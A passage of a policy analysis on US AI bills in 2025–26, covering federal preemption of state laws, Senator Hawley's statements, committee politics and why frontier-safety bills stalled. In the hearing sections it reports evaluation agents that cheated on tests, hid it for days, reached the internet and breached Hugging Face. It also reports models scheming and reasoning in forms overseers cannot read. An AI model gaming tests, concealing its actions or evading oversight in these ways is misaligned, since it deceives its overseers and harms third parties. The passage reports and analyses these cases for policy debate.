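- incident reports, including reports of "loss of control over a deployed model".

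A separate savings clause lists the state laws that would remain in force. These include laws that protect minors from harm caused by the use of AI systems, including sexually explicit content, encouragement of self-harm and exploitation. States could also keep regulating those who use or deploy AI, as long as they placed no duties on developers about how to build, test or release a model.

If Utah had enacted HB 286, the FRONTIER Act would probably have preempted only part of it. The public safety plans and incident reports would have fallen within section 9, but there would have been a good argument that the child-protection plans survived, even though they applied to the same companies. The text does not make clear whether the word "new" is meant to spare obligations that already existed when Congress acted. If it is, California's law could continue, but other states could no longer copy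 it.

In return for preempting state rules, the FRONTIER Act imposes duties on frontier developers nationwide, and it counts both loss of control and certain kinds of deception by a model as critical safety incidents. An advocate could reasonably accept one good federal rule in place of several state ones. The moratorium that the House passed in 2025 would have removed the state rules without replacing them.

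The Act's preemption of state law could cover more models than its own duties do. Those duties apply only once a model's training has passed 10^26 operations, counting later training as well as the first run. Section 9, which preempts state law, refers more broadly to "an AI model". A company that stayed below the threshold would owe the federal government no incident reports, and a state might be unable to require any. The subheadings in section 9 use the word "frontier", so a court could read the section more narrowly. The gap could also grow, because the Act lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it, even if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

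### Are child-safety rules regularly spared?

| Proposal | State rules on child safety | State rules on frontier safety | Federal duties in their place |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | AI-specific rules suspended | Suspended | None |
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | Spared, unless too burdensome | Suspended in states that took the new federal money | None |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Advisers told to spare them | No exception | None |
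| Blackburn's outline, December 2025 | No displacement mentioned | Displaced for catastrophic risk | Safety protocols, reports and testing |
| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Stronger chatbot rules spared | Not expressly displaced | Testing |
| White House framework, March 2026 | General laws spared | Displaced for AI development | None comparable |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Spared | Displaced for disclosure, audits and incident reports | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |

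Every proposal in the table after the original moratorium leaves at least some room for state rules on child safety. Most also displace state rules on frontier safety or leave them open to preemption. The exception is Blackburn's March draft, which preserves both kinds of state rules. The pattern is fairly regular, but it comes from a handful of proposals by people who were negotiating with one another, and Congress has enacted none of them.

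The difference has a reasonable justification. A developer trains a frontier model once and offers it everywhere, so one state's rule about training affects the whole country, and fifty different testing rules for the same model would be wasteful. A rule about what a chatbot may say to a child can apply state by state if the company knows where its users live, and protecting children is a traditional job of state governments. But the argument is weaker for the frontier laws that states have considered, which mostly require a company to publish a plan and report serious incidents. Complying with a second state's law adds little cost if it requires the same document.

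Politics probably explains the rest. Parents who have lost children can describe the harm to a committee, and few senators want to vote to suspend the laws those parents support. Frontier safety has no comparable group of victims. An exception for children therefore removes the most effective opposition to preemption without giving up anything that frontier developers mainly care about. The exception was not enough in the summer of 2025, when Blackburn abandoned the compromise and almost the whole Senate followed her. In the broad coalition that wrote to senators in September 2026, family groups and AI safety groups both asked Congress to let states go beyond the federal minimum.

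The order of negotiation matters for a package that combines preemption with a federal testing programme. Its sponsors could begin with the bargain in Blackburn's December outline, in which federal duties replace state rules on catastrophic risk. If opponents then removed the federal duties but left the preemption clause in place, frontier model developers would have fewer obligations than before Congress acted.

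## What the sponsors say the danger is

Few senators negotiating a package like Blackburn's will read every title, so they rely partly on what the sponsors say each one is for. For most of the period, Hawley said the danger came from powerful companies and the people who run them. In September 2026 he began to write about AI agents that act on their own, but he still mostly blamed their makers.

### Speeches and releases before the intrusion

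Hawley spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on 4 September 2025, 25 days before he introduced the Risk Evaluation Act. His subject was transhumanism, the hope of using technology to escape human limits such as ageing and death. He argued that this hope, as well as money, drives AI industry leaders, and that they despise ordinary people and want to rule in their place.

Hawley mentioned superintelligence once in his speech, as a step toward the bodiless life he said the industry wants. He described a future in which the people who build it get what they want and everyone else suffers. The bill defines superintelligence partly by its potential to get around human control. The advocates fear that even the builders would not get what they want.

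Most of the proposals in Senator Josh Hawley's speech concerned jobs, personal data, children and the right of states to regulate AI. In one sentence that anticipated the bill, he said the government should inspect all frontier systems "so we can better understand what the tech titans plan to build and deploy". The stated purpose is to learn what companies are planning, whereas a test for loss of control looks for behaviour that nobody planned. Four days later, *ICYMI* (2025), a release from Hawley's office, publicised four passages from the speech. It left out the sentence on inspection, although the third passage, on children, begins with the sentence immediately after it.

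The senators were little more explicit about the danger when they introduced the bill. In his office's release, Senator Josh Hawley said the risks of Big Tech's technology were growing "unchecked and underreported", and that national security, civil liberties and labour protections must not "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal said companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. He wanted a federal body to examine models for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties.

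All of these dangers appear in some form in the bill's definition of an adverse AI incident, if "national security" is read as covering weaponisation by an adversary. The definition also includes loss of control and scheming, which neither senator's statement mentions. The bill's operative text does not address the cause Blumenthal gave, since the Energy Department would test careful and careless companies' models equally thoroughly.

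Hawley's descriptions of his other bills match their texts more closely. In July 2025 he said that AI companies were "robbing the American people blind", according to his office, and his data bill would let people sue companies that take their work. For the AI LEAD Act, his office quotes him comparing AI to a defective toy car that injures a child. This is a fair description of a product liability law, though it leaves out the danger of a product pursuing goals of its own. His office's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025) presents the GUARD Act as a ban on AI companions for minors, with new crimes for companies, and the bill contains both.

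In Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026), Hawley said that talking to parents whose children had used harmful chatbots, and seeing the transcripts, convinced him "to my core" that Congress had to act. He wanted Republicans to campaign on children's safety and electricity bills. These concerns explain the GUARD Act well, but they don't make clear why he sponsored a bill about systems that subvert their own shutdown mechanisms.

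In June 2026 Hawley published an essay in The Free Press headlined "AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It" (Hawley 2026, *Hawley Op-Ed*). The headline sounds like the advocates' warning, but the essay is instead about jobs, data centres and safety. Hawley calls AI "a tool that can be used for good or for ill". Under safety, he writes that the most dangerous frontier of AI is "your child's bedroom" and tells the story of Adam Raine, the teenager who died after months of conversations with ChatGPT. He ends with C.S. Lewis's warning that the conquest of nature becomes the conquest of some people by others.

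A tool that obeys its owner can help one group dominate another. That is a serious political danger that many advocates also worry about, but it requires the owner to stay in control. An editor may have written the headline, so it would be unfair to make much of the mismatch.

Blackburn came closer to the bill's language. The short item on testing in her March 2026 release mentioned "loss-of-control scenarios" as well as weaponisation, so it attributed the harm partly to the AI system itself, as the bill does.

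### Hawley's letter to OpenAI

Hawley changed his emphasis after the Hugging Face intrusion. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) quotes the six-page letter he sent to Sam Altman on 9 September, in which he cited the agents' "autonomous collusion and subversion of human oversight". The phrase closely resembles the Risk Evaluation Act's clause about systems that subvert oversight. Hawley wrote that he was even more alarmed that OpenAI had known about the rogue behaviour and let its evaluations continue.

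This goes somewhat beyond his evidence. He relied on the independent assessment by METR and Redwood, which did not determine when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. OpenAI's account partly supports him, since one team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. But a few employees could have noticed something odd without the company deciding to ignore it.

The letter also contains his most direct reference to the existential warning. According to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, he cited three Anthropic researchers who had publicly estimated a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. He gave no estimate of his own. His questions included whether agents could break into critical infrastructure and who would be legally liable.

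Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, an Associated Press report, describes Hawley and the Maryland Democrat Chris Van Hollen as "worried about the existential risk" of AI, though Hawley's quoted words are more cautious. The report also quotes Bernie Sanders, who said that company leaders acknowledge that the technology "is escaping their control". Sanders's bill addresses roughly that danger by banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a regulator has set safety rules.

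### The op-ed and the hearing of 30 September

Hawley set out his new liability proposal in the Washington Post on 29 September. According to MeriTalk, he wrote that companies should be liable for their agents' actions when they design the agents "in a reckless fashion", and that users should be liable when they deploy them recklessly. In this account, liability depends on human recklessness even though the agents do the damage.

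The next day he chaired a hearing on rogue AI in a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee. He had invited Altman, who declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday.

Hawley said he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence. He seemed impatient with the question and wanted to discuss how to hold companies accountable instead of "all of this talk about the end of the world". He was especially hostile to executives who had warned of catastrophe while, in his account, seeking an antitrust exemption, permission to work together and a part in writing the rules. "No to them colluding any further," he said.

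His suspicion is understandable, because companies have often used safety rules to keep out competitors. But the executives' motives are weak evidence of whether anyone can control their systems. An honest executive might also want an antitrust exemption, since antitrust law can prevent rivals from agreeing to slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, complained that it and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. If he is right, companies that aren't allowed to cooperate will keep racing unless the government slows them down, and neither the testing bill nor the new liability bill limits their pace.

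Other Republicans, including Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, described a different danger, competition with China. Ernst said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet as severely as China's does would let rogue agents run loose in its economy. The Risk Evaluation Act mentions foreign adversaries only as people who might weaponise an AI system, and does not cover the risk of China overtaking America.

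Blumenthal urged support for the Risk Evaluation Act at the hearing. He also dismissed the "morally binding" safety pledge that AI executives had signed at the White House the day before. According to Krishnan, he objected that a company could choose to stop being morally bound.

### What the witnesses said

Chris Painter, the president of METR, attributed the intrusion to the agents' own behaviour. He began *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) by saying that policymakers needed factual information about "what we have actually observed from AI systems".

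*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Painter's testimony about what METR had observed. He said that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, and that agents worked out how to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it. He called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot of this much more ambitious goal".

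Painter's account fits the definitions in the Risk Evaluation Act better than Hawley's product comparisons do, because the agents pursued unintended goals and tried to conceal what they had done. Painter wanted the government and companies to tell the public more about models' capabilities, how well safeguards work, and incidents of unwanted behaviour. The bill would not achieve this, because it requires no incident reports and much of its testing would be classified. Hawley's liability plan would reveal such facts mainly when someone sued or prosecuted a company.

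Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. He told senators that researchers already see models scheming, which he described as knowingly deceiving people while pursuing other goals. The bill's definition of scheming requires only the deception. Hobbhahn also wanted independent evaluations throughout development and internal use, but the bill requires cooperation only as a condition of release.

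Hobbhahn added a worry that none of the sponsors had raised, that people might be unable to understand how AI systems reason. Researchers can often read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and METR used such records to show that the agents knew they were exceeding their assignment. Gallego asked how soon AI systems would communicate in a form people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied, because researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English. He said nobody yet has a reliable technical solution. Training another model to translate might work, but he thought it would be brittle.

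Some of the testimony concerned other dangers. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, described an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The system directed the attacker towards the utility's control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords, but failed because the utility had changed the default passwords. This is a case of weaponisation, because the AI was doing what its user wanted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, returned to loss of control, warning that companies might put AI systems in charge of building their successors, which would reduce direct human supervision.

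### Comparing the statements with the bills

| Date | Statement | Main cause of harm | Does the bill's text agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Hawley on the data bill | Companies that take people's work | Yes |
| 4 September 2025 | Hawley at the conservative conference | A technological elite | No; the Risk Evaluation Act concerns systems that may defy their makers |
| 29 September 2025 | Hawley on the Risk Evaluation Act | Big Tech's unchecked technology | Partly; the text adds loss of control and scheming |
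| 29 September 2025 | Blumenthal on the same bill | Careless companies and dangerous models | Partly; the text does not require carelessness |
| 30 September 2025 | Hawley on the AI LEAD Act | The maker of a defective product | Yes |
| October 2025 | Hawley's office on the GUARD Act | Companies whose chatbots harm children | Yes |
| March 2026 | Blackburn on the testing title of her draft | AI systems and foreign adversaries | Yes, though the text lists more dangers |
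| 9 September 2026 | Hawley's letter to OpenAI | The agents, and even more the company | Partly; the Risk Evaluation Act covers the agents' behaviour but does not penalise the company for it |
| 29 and 30 September 2026 | Hawley in the Washington Post and at the hearing | Reckless makers and users | Yes, in the AI Agent Accountability Act |

The gap is largest for the Risk Evaluation Act, whose text is much closer to the advocates' warning than Hawley's speeches are. The bill would require the Energy Department to look for systems that deceive their designers and to help Congress judge whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity". Hawley's essay in The Free Press, published eight months after he introduced the bill, does not discuss any of this.

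On one point, though, he goes further in speech than in his latest bill. At the hearing he summed up his principle as "if you break it, you pay for it". Taken literally, this is strict liability, which would cover even a loss of control that is nobody's fault. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced with Chris Murphy soon after the hearing, generally imposes liability only for recklessness or a lack of reasonable safeguards.

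Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm had urged senators at the same hearing to adopt strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Hawley may not have intended anything so strict, since he also spoke of products made "in a reckless kind of way". But in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, he again said that companies should be responsible for "any damage that is caused". Taken alone, that phrase describes a stronger law than the one he proposed.

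Hawley's letter to OpenAI also goes further than the Risk Evaluation Act by demanding an explanation of an incident inside the company involving a model it had not released. The Act would not have required OpenAI to report the incident.

### The advocates' part

Some of the Risk Evaluation Act's language comes from AI safety research. The bill defines "scheming", which is the researchers' term, and a senator worried only about jobs and civil liberties would have no obvious reason to define it. Whoever drafted the bill had probably read this research or talked to people who had. The wording doesn't show who the drafters were or whether an advocacy group supplied any of the text.

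Advocates who endorsed the two proposals warned about loss of control more plainly than the senators did in their own quotations. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation said developers' systems would be tested for loss of control, among other things. MacKenzie quotes the group's president, Brad Carson, who described the legislation as the senators' own and did not say whether his group had helped write it. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network praised the same testing programme in Blackburn's draft.

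The advocates have also addressed the sponsors directly. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified before Blumenthal and Hawley in 2023. Three of the witnesses at Hawley's 2026 hearing, Painter, Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo, work mainly on the dangers of advanced AI. Hawley chaired that hearing, so he almost certainly heard the warning in some detail.

After someone posted Hawley's 2025 conference speech on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI, a reader recommended alliances with politicians like him to slow down reckless development. The reader conceded that Hawley might be less attuned to existential risk than a typical member of the movement, but valued his resistance to the industry's lobbyists. This was the only comment on the post, so it is weak evidence about the movement as a whole, but it shows how an advocate could accept the change of message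 to gain a powerful ally.

### Has Hawley replaced the warning?

One interpretation is that Hawley took the advocates' definitions but replaced their explanation of the danger with a story about corporate greed. In his speeches, he nearly always blames a company or an elite. When agents did something close to what the advocates had predicted, he considered OpenAI's conduct the worse part of the incident and proposed a law that depends on human fault. He also treated talk of catastrophe as a way for executives to avoid blame.

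The other interpretation is that a legislator can act on a risk without endorsing the forecast. The text of the Risk Evaluation Act supports this. Its stated purpose is to give Congress evidence, so that lawmakers regulate "on the basis of empirical testing". The department would examine the "potential" for AI to escape human control, and would prepare options for dealing with superintelligence only "if artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise". A senator who doesn't know whether AI threatens humanity can consistently sponsor a programme to find out, and has a better reason to want one than a colleague who is already sure.

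Hawley also kept asking for the programme. About two weeks before the hearing, he and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders seeking a vote on it, and they based their case on agents that hack into public systems. This suggests that he had not abandoned the warning when he attacked corporate greed.

The second interpretation better describes what Hawley is prepared to vote for, though the first fairly describes what his audiences usually hear. A voter who knew only his speeches could reasonably conclude that better-behaved companies would solve the problem, and so could a senator deciding which parts of a package to give up. Hawley could correct that impression while still saying he has no idea whether AI will kill everyone. He could say that even an honest and careful company might build a system it cannot stop, and that the government should test for this.

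## Which provisions advanced in Congress, and why

Hawley introduced the Risk Evaluation Act and, a month later, the GUARD Act, both with Blumenthal. By May 2026 the GUARD Act was on the Senate calendar, ready for a floor vote, while the Risk Evaluation Act had not advanced since the day it was introduced. Only the Risk Evaluation Act addresses loss of control, but the bills also differ in whom they aim to protect, who opposes them, how novel they are and which committees received them. Any of these differences might explain why only the GUARD Act advanced.

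### Where each bill stood in December 2026

The table gives the latest reported action on each bill up to early December 2026. R, D and I stand for Republican, Democrat and independent.

| Bill | Kind of provision | Committee | Latest action | Sponsor and co-sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Loss of control; residual | Senate Commerce | Referred, 29 September 2025 | Hawley (R); 1 D, 1 R |
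| AI LEAD Act | Misconduct; partly loss of control | Senate Judiciary | Referred, 29 September 2025 | Durbin (D); Hawley (R) |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Misconduct; partly content | Senate Judiciary | Referred, July 2025 | Hawley (R); Blumenthal (D) |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Residual | Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Referred, November 2025 | Hawley (R); Warner (D) |
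| AI Agent Accountability Act | Misconduct; partly loss of control | None reported | Announced, 1 October 2026 | Hawley (R); Murphy (D) |
| Blackburn's draft package | All five kinds | None | Published as a draft, 18 March 2026 | Blackburn (R) |
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Minors; content; misconduct | Senate Judiciary | Placed on the calendar, 11 May 2026 | Hawley (R); 19, including at least 8 D and 3 R |
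| KOSA (S. 1748) | Minors; partly misconduct | Senate Commerce | Paul blocked passage, 30 September 2026 | Blackburn (R); Blumenthal (D) and others |
| NO FAKES Act | Content | Senate Judiciary | Cruz apparently blocked passage, 30 September 2026 | Blackburn (R); Coons (D) and others |
| DEFIANCE Act | Content | Senate Judiciary | Passed the Senate, January 2026 | Durbin (D), with Republican co-sponsors |
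| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Loss of control; residual | House committee stage | Introduced, 23 July 2026 | Obernolte (R); 11 from both parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Loss of control; residual | House Homeland Security | Introduced, 23 July 2026 | Lieu (D); Moran (R) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control; residual | Committee stage in both chambers | Introduced, September 2026 | Sanders (I); Casar (D) in the House |

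None of these bills is law. Any not enacted before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and the GUARD Act's unanimous committee vote would not carry over to the next Congress.

A related content provision did become law. LegisLetter's bill-tracking page *S. 2938* lists the TAKE IT DOWN Act among related measures and gives its enactment date as 19 May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI forgeries. Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar sponsored it.

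Content provisions have advanced furthest, followed by provisions on minors. Outside the child-safety bills, no misconduct provision has had a reported committee vote. Hawley's liability bills have gone no further than his testing bill, which counts against the theory that he dropped the warning about loss of control for something easier to pass.

### The letter asking for a vote

In mid-September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote on S. 2938, which had been with the Commerce Committee for almost a year. In the letter, which Solender quotes, they argued that swarms of rogue agents can "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure" and that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer".

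The request came in a week of unusual alarm about AI, just before a long recess. Ten House members, including the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, sent House leaders a similar plea that week. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and wanted immediate legislation, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. Speaker Johnson instead cancelled the last day of votes, and the House went home until after the election.

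The Senate stayed in session for two more weeks without voting on the bill. On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the election. When the Senate returned on 9 November, it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would also protect households from the cost of powering data centres.

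Hawley meanwhile did what he could without the leaders' help, holding his hearing on rogue AI in a subcommittee he chairs and announcing the AI Agent Accountability Act. He and Blumenthal then returned to AI's effects on children. Keith (2026), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*, reports that on 21 October they sent Google nine questions about how its AI tools affect pupils' learning and mental health.

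By November, S. 2938 had largely dropped out of the discussion. Crowell & Moring's survey of bills likely to matter in the next Congress covers half a dozen frontier model safety proposals, but S. 2938 is not among them. It mentions the AI Agent Accountability Act under cybersecurity.

### Similar bills from other legislators

If Hawley's reputation as a populist held S. 2938 back, then similar bills from less combative legislators should have done better.

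Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan are a good test. Obernolte chaired the House's bipartisan AI task force in the previous Congress, and few people would call him a populist. Their FRONTIER Act began as part of a discussion draft in June 2026, became a bill in July and had 11 co-sponsors by November. That sounds far better than the two on S. 2938, but the House is much larger than the Senate. Leaving out the sponsor, the shares are

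11 ÷ 434 ≈ 2.5% of the House and 2 ÷ 99 ≈ 2.0% of the Senate.

The GUARD Act's 19 co-sponsors are about 19% of the Senate.

The FRONTIER Act has not had a committee vote either. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without her fellow sponsor Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. Her version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, and would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one.

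Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would make companies keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains its terms:

- It covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million in computing and, where the operator offers it to others, only if it earned at least $500 million in the previous year.
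- Companies would report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.
- The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The bill would place no obligations on a company for an incident that occurs during structured testing or involves a system the company does not offer to anyone else. The Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted the bill, began in a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill probably would not have covered it. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November.

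The talks between John Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar are the best test because Thune, as majority leader, and Cruz, as committee chair, controlled most of the Senate procedure that had stopped Hawley. The three senators were reworking a bill that Thune and Klobuchar first introduced in 2023. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the draft would let the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and send government auditors to test their products. Companies could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block a model.

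*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described public objections from Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, though Gold still thought the bill was the most likely route to action that year. By the end of the month the talks had stopped. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any markup would have to wait until after the election, adding, "I'm frustrated by that."

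The Sanders-Casar ban on superintelligence is less informative, because a bill that drastic would probably stall whoever sponsored it.

Populist sponsorship therefore looks like a weak explanation. Bills on advanced AI from a technically minded Republican, a Democratic leader-in-waiting and the majority leader all failed to get out of committee. The comparison is slightly unfair to the two House bills, which had existed for less than five months, much of it recess, while the GUARD Act took six months to reach its committee vote. But S. 2938 had more than nine months before the Hugging Face intrusion became public, and the only other bill that existed then to compete with it was the dormant 2023 bill.

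### Identifiable victims

The Judiciary Committee acted on chatbots before anyone acted on testing. The main reason is probably that senators respond to people who show up in person. Parents who came to the GUARD Act's markup could describe what had happened to their own children, while the Hugging Face intrusion had a corporate victim and no reported injuries.

Victims' deaths cannot fully explain which provisions advanced, because the AI LEAD Act's findings cite the same kind of deaths and that bill has had no vote. Victims also seem to help a bill more in committee than on the floor. The GUARD Act has awaited a floor vote since May, and Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face* notes that a bipartisan bill on children's internet safety has stalled repeatedly.

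In the latest attempt to pass KOSA, the House and Senate could not agree on a text, despite sympathetic victims, large majorities and a cause that nearly everyone claimed to support. In June, the House passed its own package without the duty of care, with 162 Republicans and 104 Democrats in favour. The Commerce Committee approved the Senate bill, which included the duty, by voice vote on 5 August. Biometric Update reports that Blackburn and Blumenthal refused to support any version without the duty, while Rand Paul blocked the Senate bill because it contained one.

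Under this explanation, a senator may understand the warning about loss of control and still put a harm that has already happened ahead of one that might, especially since the worst outcome advocates fear would leave no survivors to testify. But the message could still be distorted indirectly. A sponsor who wants support will look for victims, and he may end up describing the harm his witnesses suffered instead of the danger his bill addresses.

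Some groups that care about children rank the two problems differently. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, joined the coalition that sent the Senate a letter from ARI in September. The letter lists further rules on child chatbots among "other important measures" that deserve attention, rather than among its minimum demands.

### Industry lobbying

When Blackburn co-sponsored S. 2938, Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that she might have enough influence to get the bill considered in committee, but that the AI industry's opposition might stop it. This is plausible, since the bill would make companies hand over their most valuable secrets.

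But industry groups also openly opposed the GUARD Act, which the committee approved by 22 votes to 0. Lobbying would explain the difference only if it were much more effective against testing than against age checks. It may be, because senators can vote against a testing programme without disappointing many voters, but can expect attack advertisements if they vote against a bill that grieving parents support.

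The executives have publicly called for regulation, but a company can want some rules and still lobby hard against Hawley's. Disclosure reports don't settle whether any did, because they give a company's total spending for a quarter rather than its spending against one bill or clause.

A lobbyist trying to defeat a bill can accept the warning that AI might escape control and still argue that secret government testing is the wrong answer, or that China will benefit. Misreadings of S. 2938 as a licensing or nationalisation law would also help him, but they misdescribe the bill's remedy, not the danger its advocates warn about.

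### White House opposition

Trump's opposition explains the lack of progress better than lobbying does, at least for frontier bills. He said in September that existing authorities were adequate to regulate and prosecute technology companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he would not sign new rules for AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) also linked the lack of consensus to his opposition. A majority leader has little reason to spend days of floor time on a bill that his own party's president will veto.

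The administration was willing to intervene in the industry, however. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that the administration forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. An executive order of 2 June also asked companies to submit advanced models for voluntary testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Five Democratic senators complained that this process was unpredictable and needed a basis in statute. Trump seems to have objected mainly to Congress imposing lasting duties, since his own officials could still act case by case.

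Trump's position is also consistent with content provisions advancing further, since he signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It explains less well why loss-of-control provisions stalled in committee, because a committee can hold a hearing or a markup without the president's permission. Thune and Cruz were also still negotiating their draft on the day he called the danger a hoax.

Trump heard the advocates' warning but did not believe it. His post describes the claim as AI taking over the world and destroying humanity, which is a crude but recognisable version of what they say.

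### Cost and novelty

The GUARD Act relies on age checks, fines and enforcement by attorneys general, all of which legislators have used before. Cautious senators might well want to wait on S. 2938 because it would create a programme with no close precedent, in which a federal department tests commercial AI systems for deception and makes contingency plans for superintelligence.

Cost is a weaker explanation than novelty. S. 2938 provides no new money, so its text gave senators worried about spending nothing to object to. The AI Kill Switch Act would cost the government little, because Homeland Security would mostly write rules and receive reports, yet the bill has not advanced. But novelty does not explain every stalled idea, since by September 2026 senators had had almost three years to get used to the Thune-Klobuchar bill.

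A senator who hesitates because the programme is strange may have understood the danger correctly. Sponsors distort the danger when they try to make it seem familiar. Hawley did something like this at his hearing when he said of AI agents, "At the end of the day, they're a product," according to MeriTalk. Legislators are familiar with product law, but ordinary products do not hide their defects from the manufacturer, as AI agents might.

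### The sponsors' own priorities

Hawley worked much harder, or at least more visibly, for the GUARD Act than for S. 2938. He rewrote the GUARD Act for the markup and appeared with the families. Its co-sponsors include conservatives such as Mike Lee and Tom Cotton and Democrats such as Murphy and Peter Welch. Besides Blumenthal, S. 2938 gained only one co-sponsor in its first nine months, Blackburn. According to LegisLetter, she was the only one of the Commerce Committee's 28 members to sign on, and the committee's other 14 Republicans had not.

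Colleagues may have refused, so a low count does not prove a lack of effort. Hawley also asked for a vote and investigated OpenAI. But the letter came only after the intrusion and the September alarm had made the subject urgent, and his next legislative move was a new liability bill.

This is the explanation that most plausibly involves a distorted message. If Hawley thinks the underlying problem is reckless companies, he would see a law that punishes recklessness as an adequate substitute for government testing and have little reason to keep fighting for both. An advocate who believes that careful companies can also lose control of AI would not accept the substitution. Hawley's actions are also consistent with a tactical choice, since S. 2938 was stuck and a bill on hacking would build on an existing criminal law.

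### Judiciary and Commerce

Hawley and Blumenthal sit on the Judiciary Committee, which received the GUARD Act, but not on Commerce, which received S. 2938. Hawley could offer amendments in Judiciary and press its chair, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, in person. He depended on Cruz for a markup in Commerce, but Cruz was working on a rival bill and had no obvious reason to schedule one.

If jurisdiction were decisive, a bill's fate should depend mainly on its committee. The record looks different:

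| Committee | Bills on children's safety | Other bills regulating AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judiciary | GUARD Act: approved | AI LEAD Act and Hawley's data bill: no reported vote |
| Commerce | KOSA and the CHATBOT Act: approved | Risk Evaluation Act: no reported vote |

In both committees, the bills that advanced differed in subject from those that did not. Cruz's committee was willing to regulate chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four child-safety proposals in one day in August 2026. One was KOSA, whose lead Democrat, Blumenthal, is not on the committee. Another was Cruz's own CHATBOT Act, so his preferences still mattered, but they evidently did not rule out AI regulation.

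Jurisdiction is probably why S. 2938 did not get a hearing. Hawley has shown that he will hold a hearing on rogue AI when he chairs the panel, and even a subcommittee hearing would have drawn attention to the bill. But jurisdiction does not explain why the bill lacked votes.

An unlucky referral does not by itself show whether senators understood the warning. But a sponsor can influence which committee receives his bill, and doing so may change the text. The GUARD Act's criminal offences made the Judiciary Committee a natural choice. If Hawley had wanted the testing bill to go to that committee's friendlier chair too, he might have built it around new crimes. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, so the loss-of-control provision would have become one about misconduct, dependent on what a company knew or recklessly ignored.

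The most likely explanation is that the child-safety bills cleared committee because they addressed harms with identifiable victims, and that the president's opposition discouraged Republican leaders from forcing a frontier bill to the floor. Hawley's priorities and Cruz's rival bill reduced the already poor chances of S. 2938 in particular.

### What the Democratic majorities change

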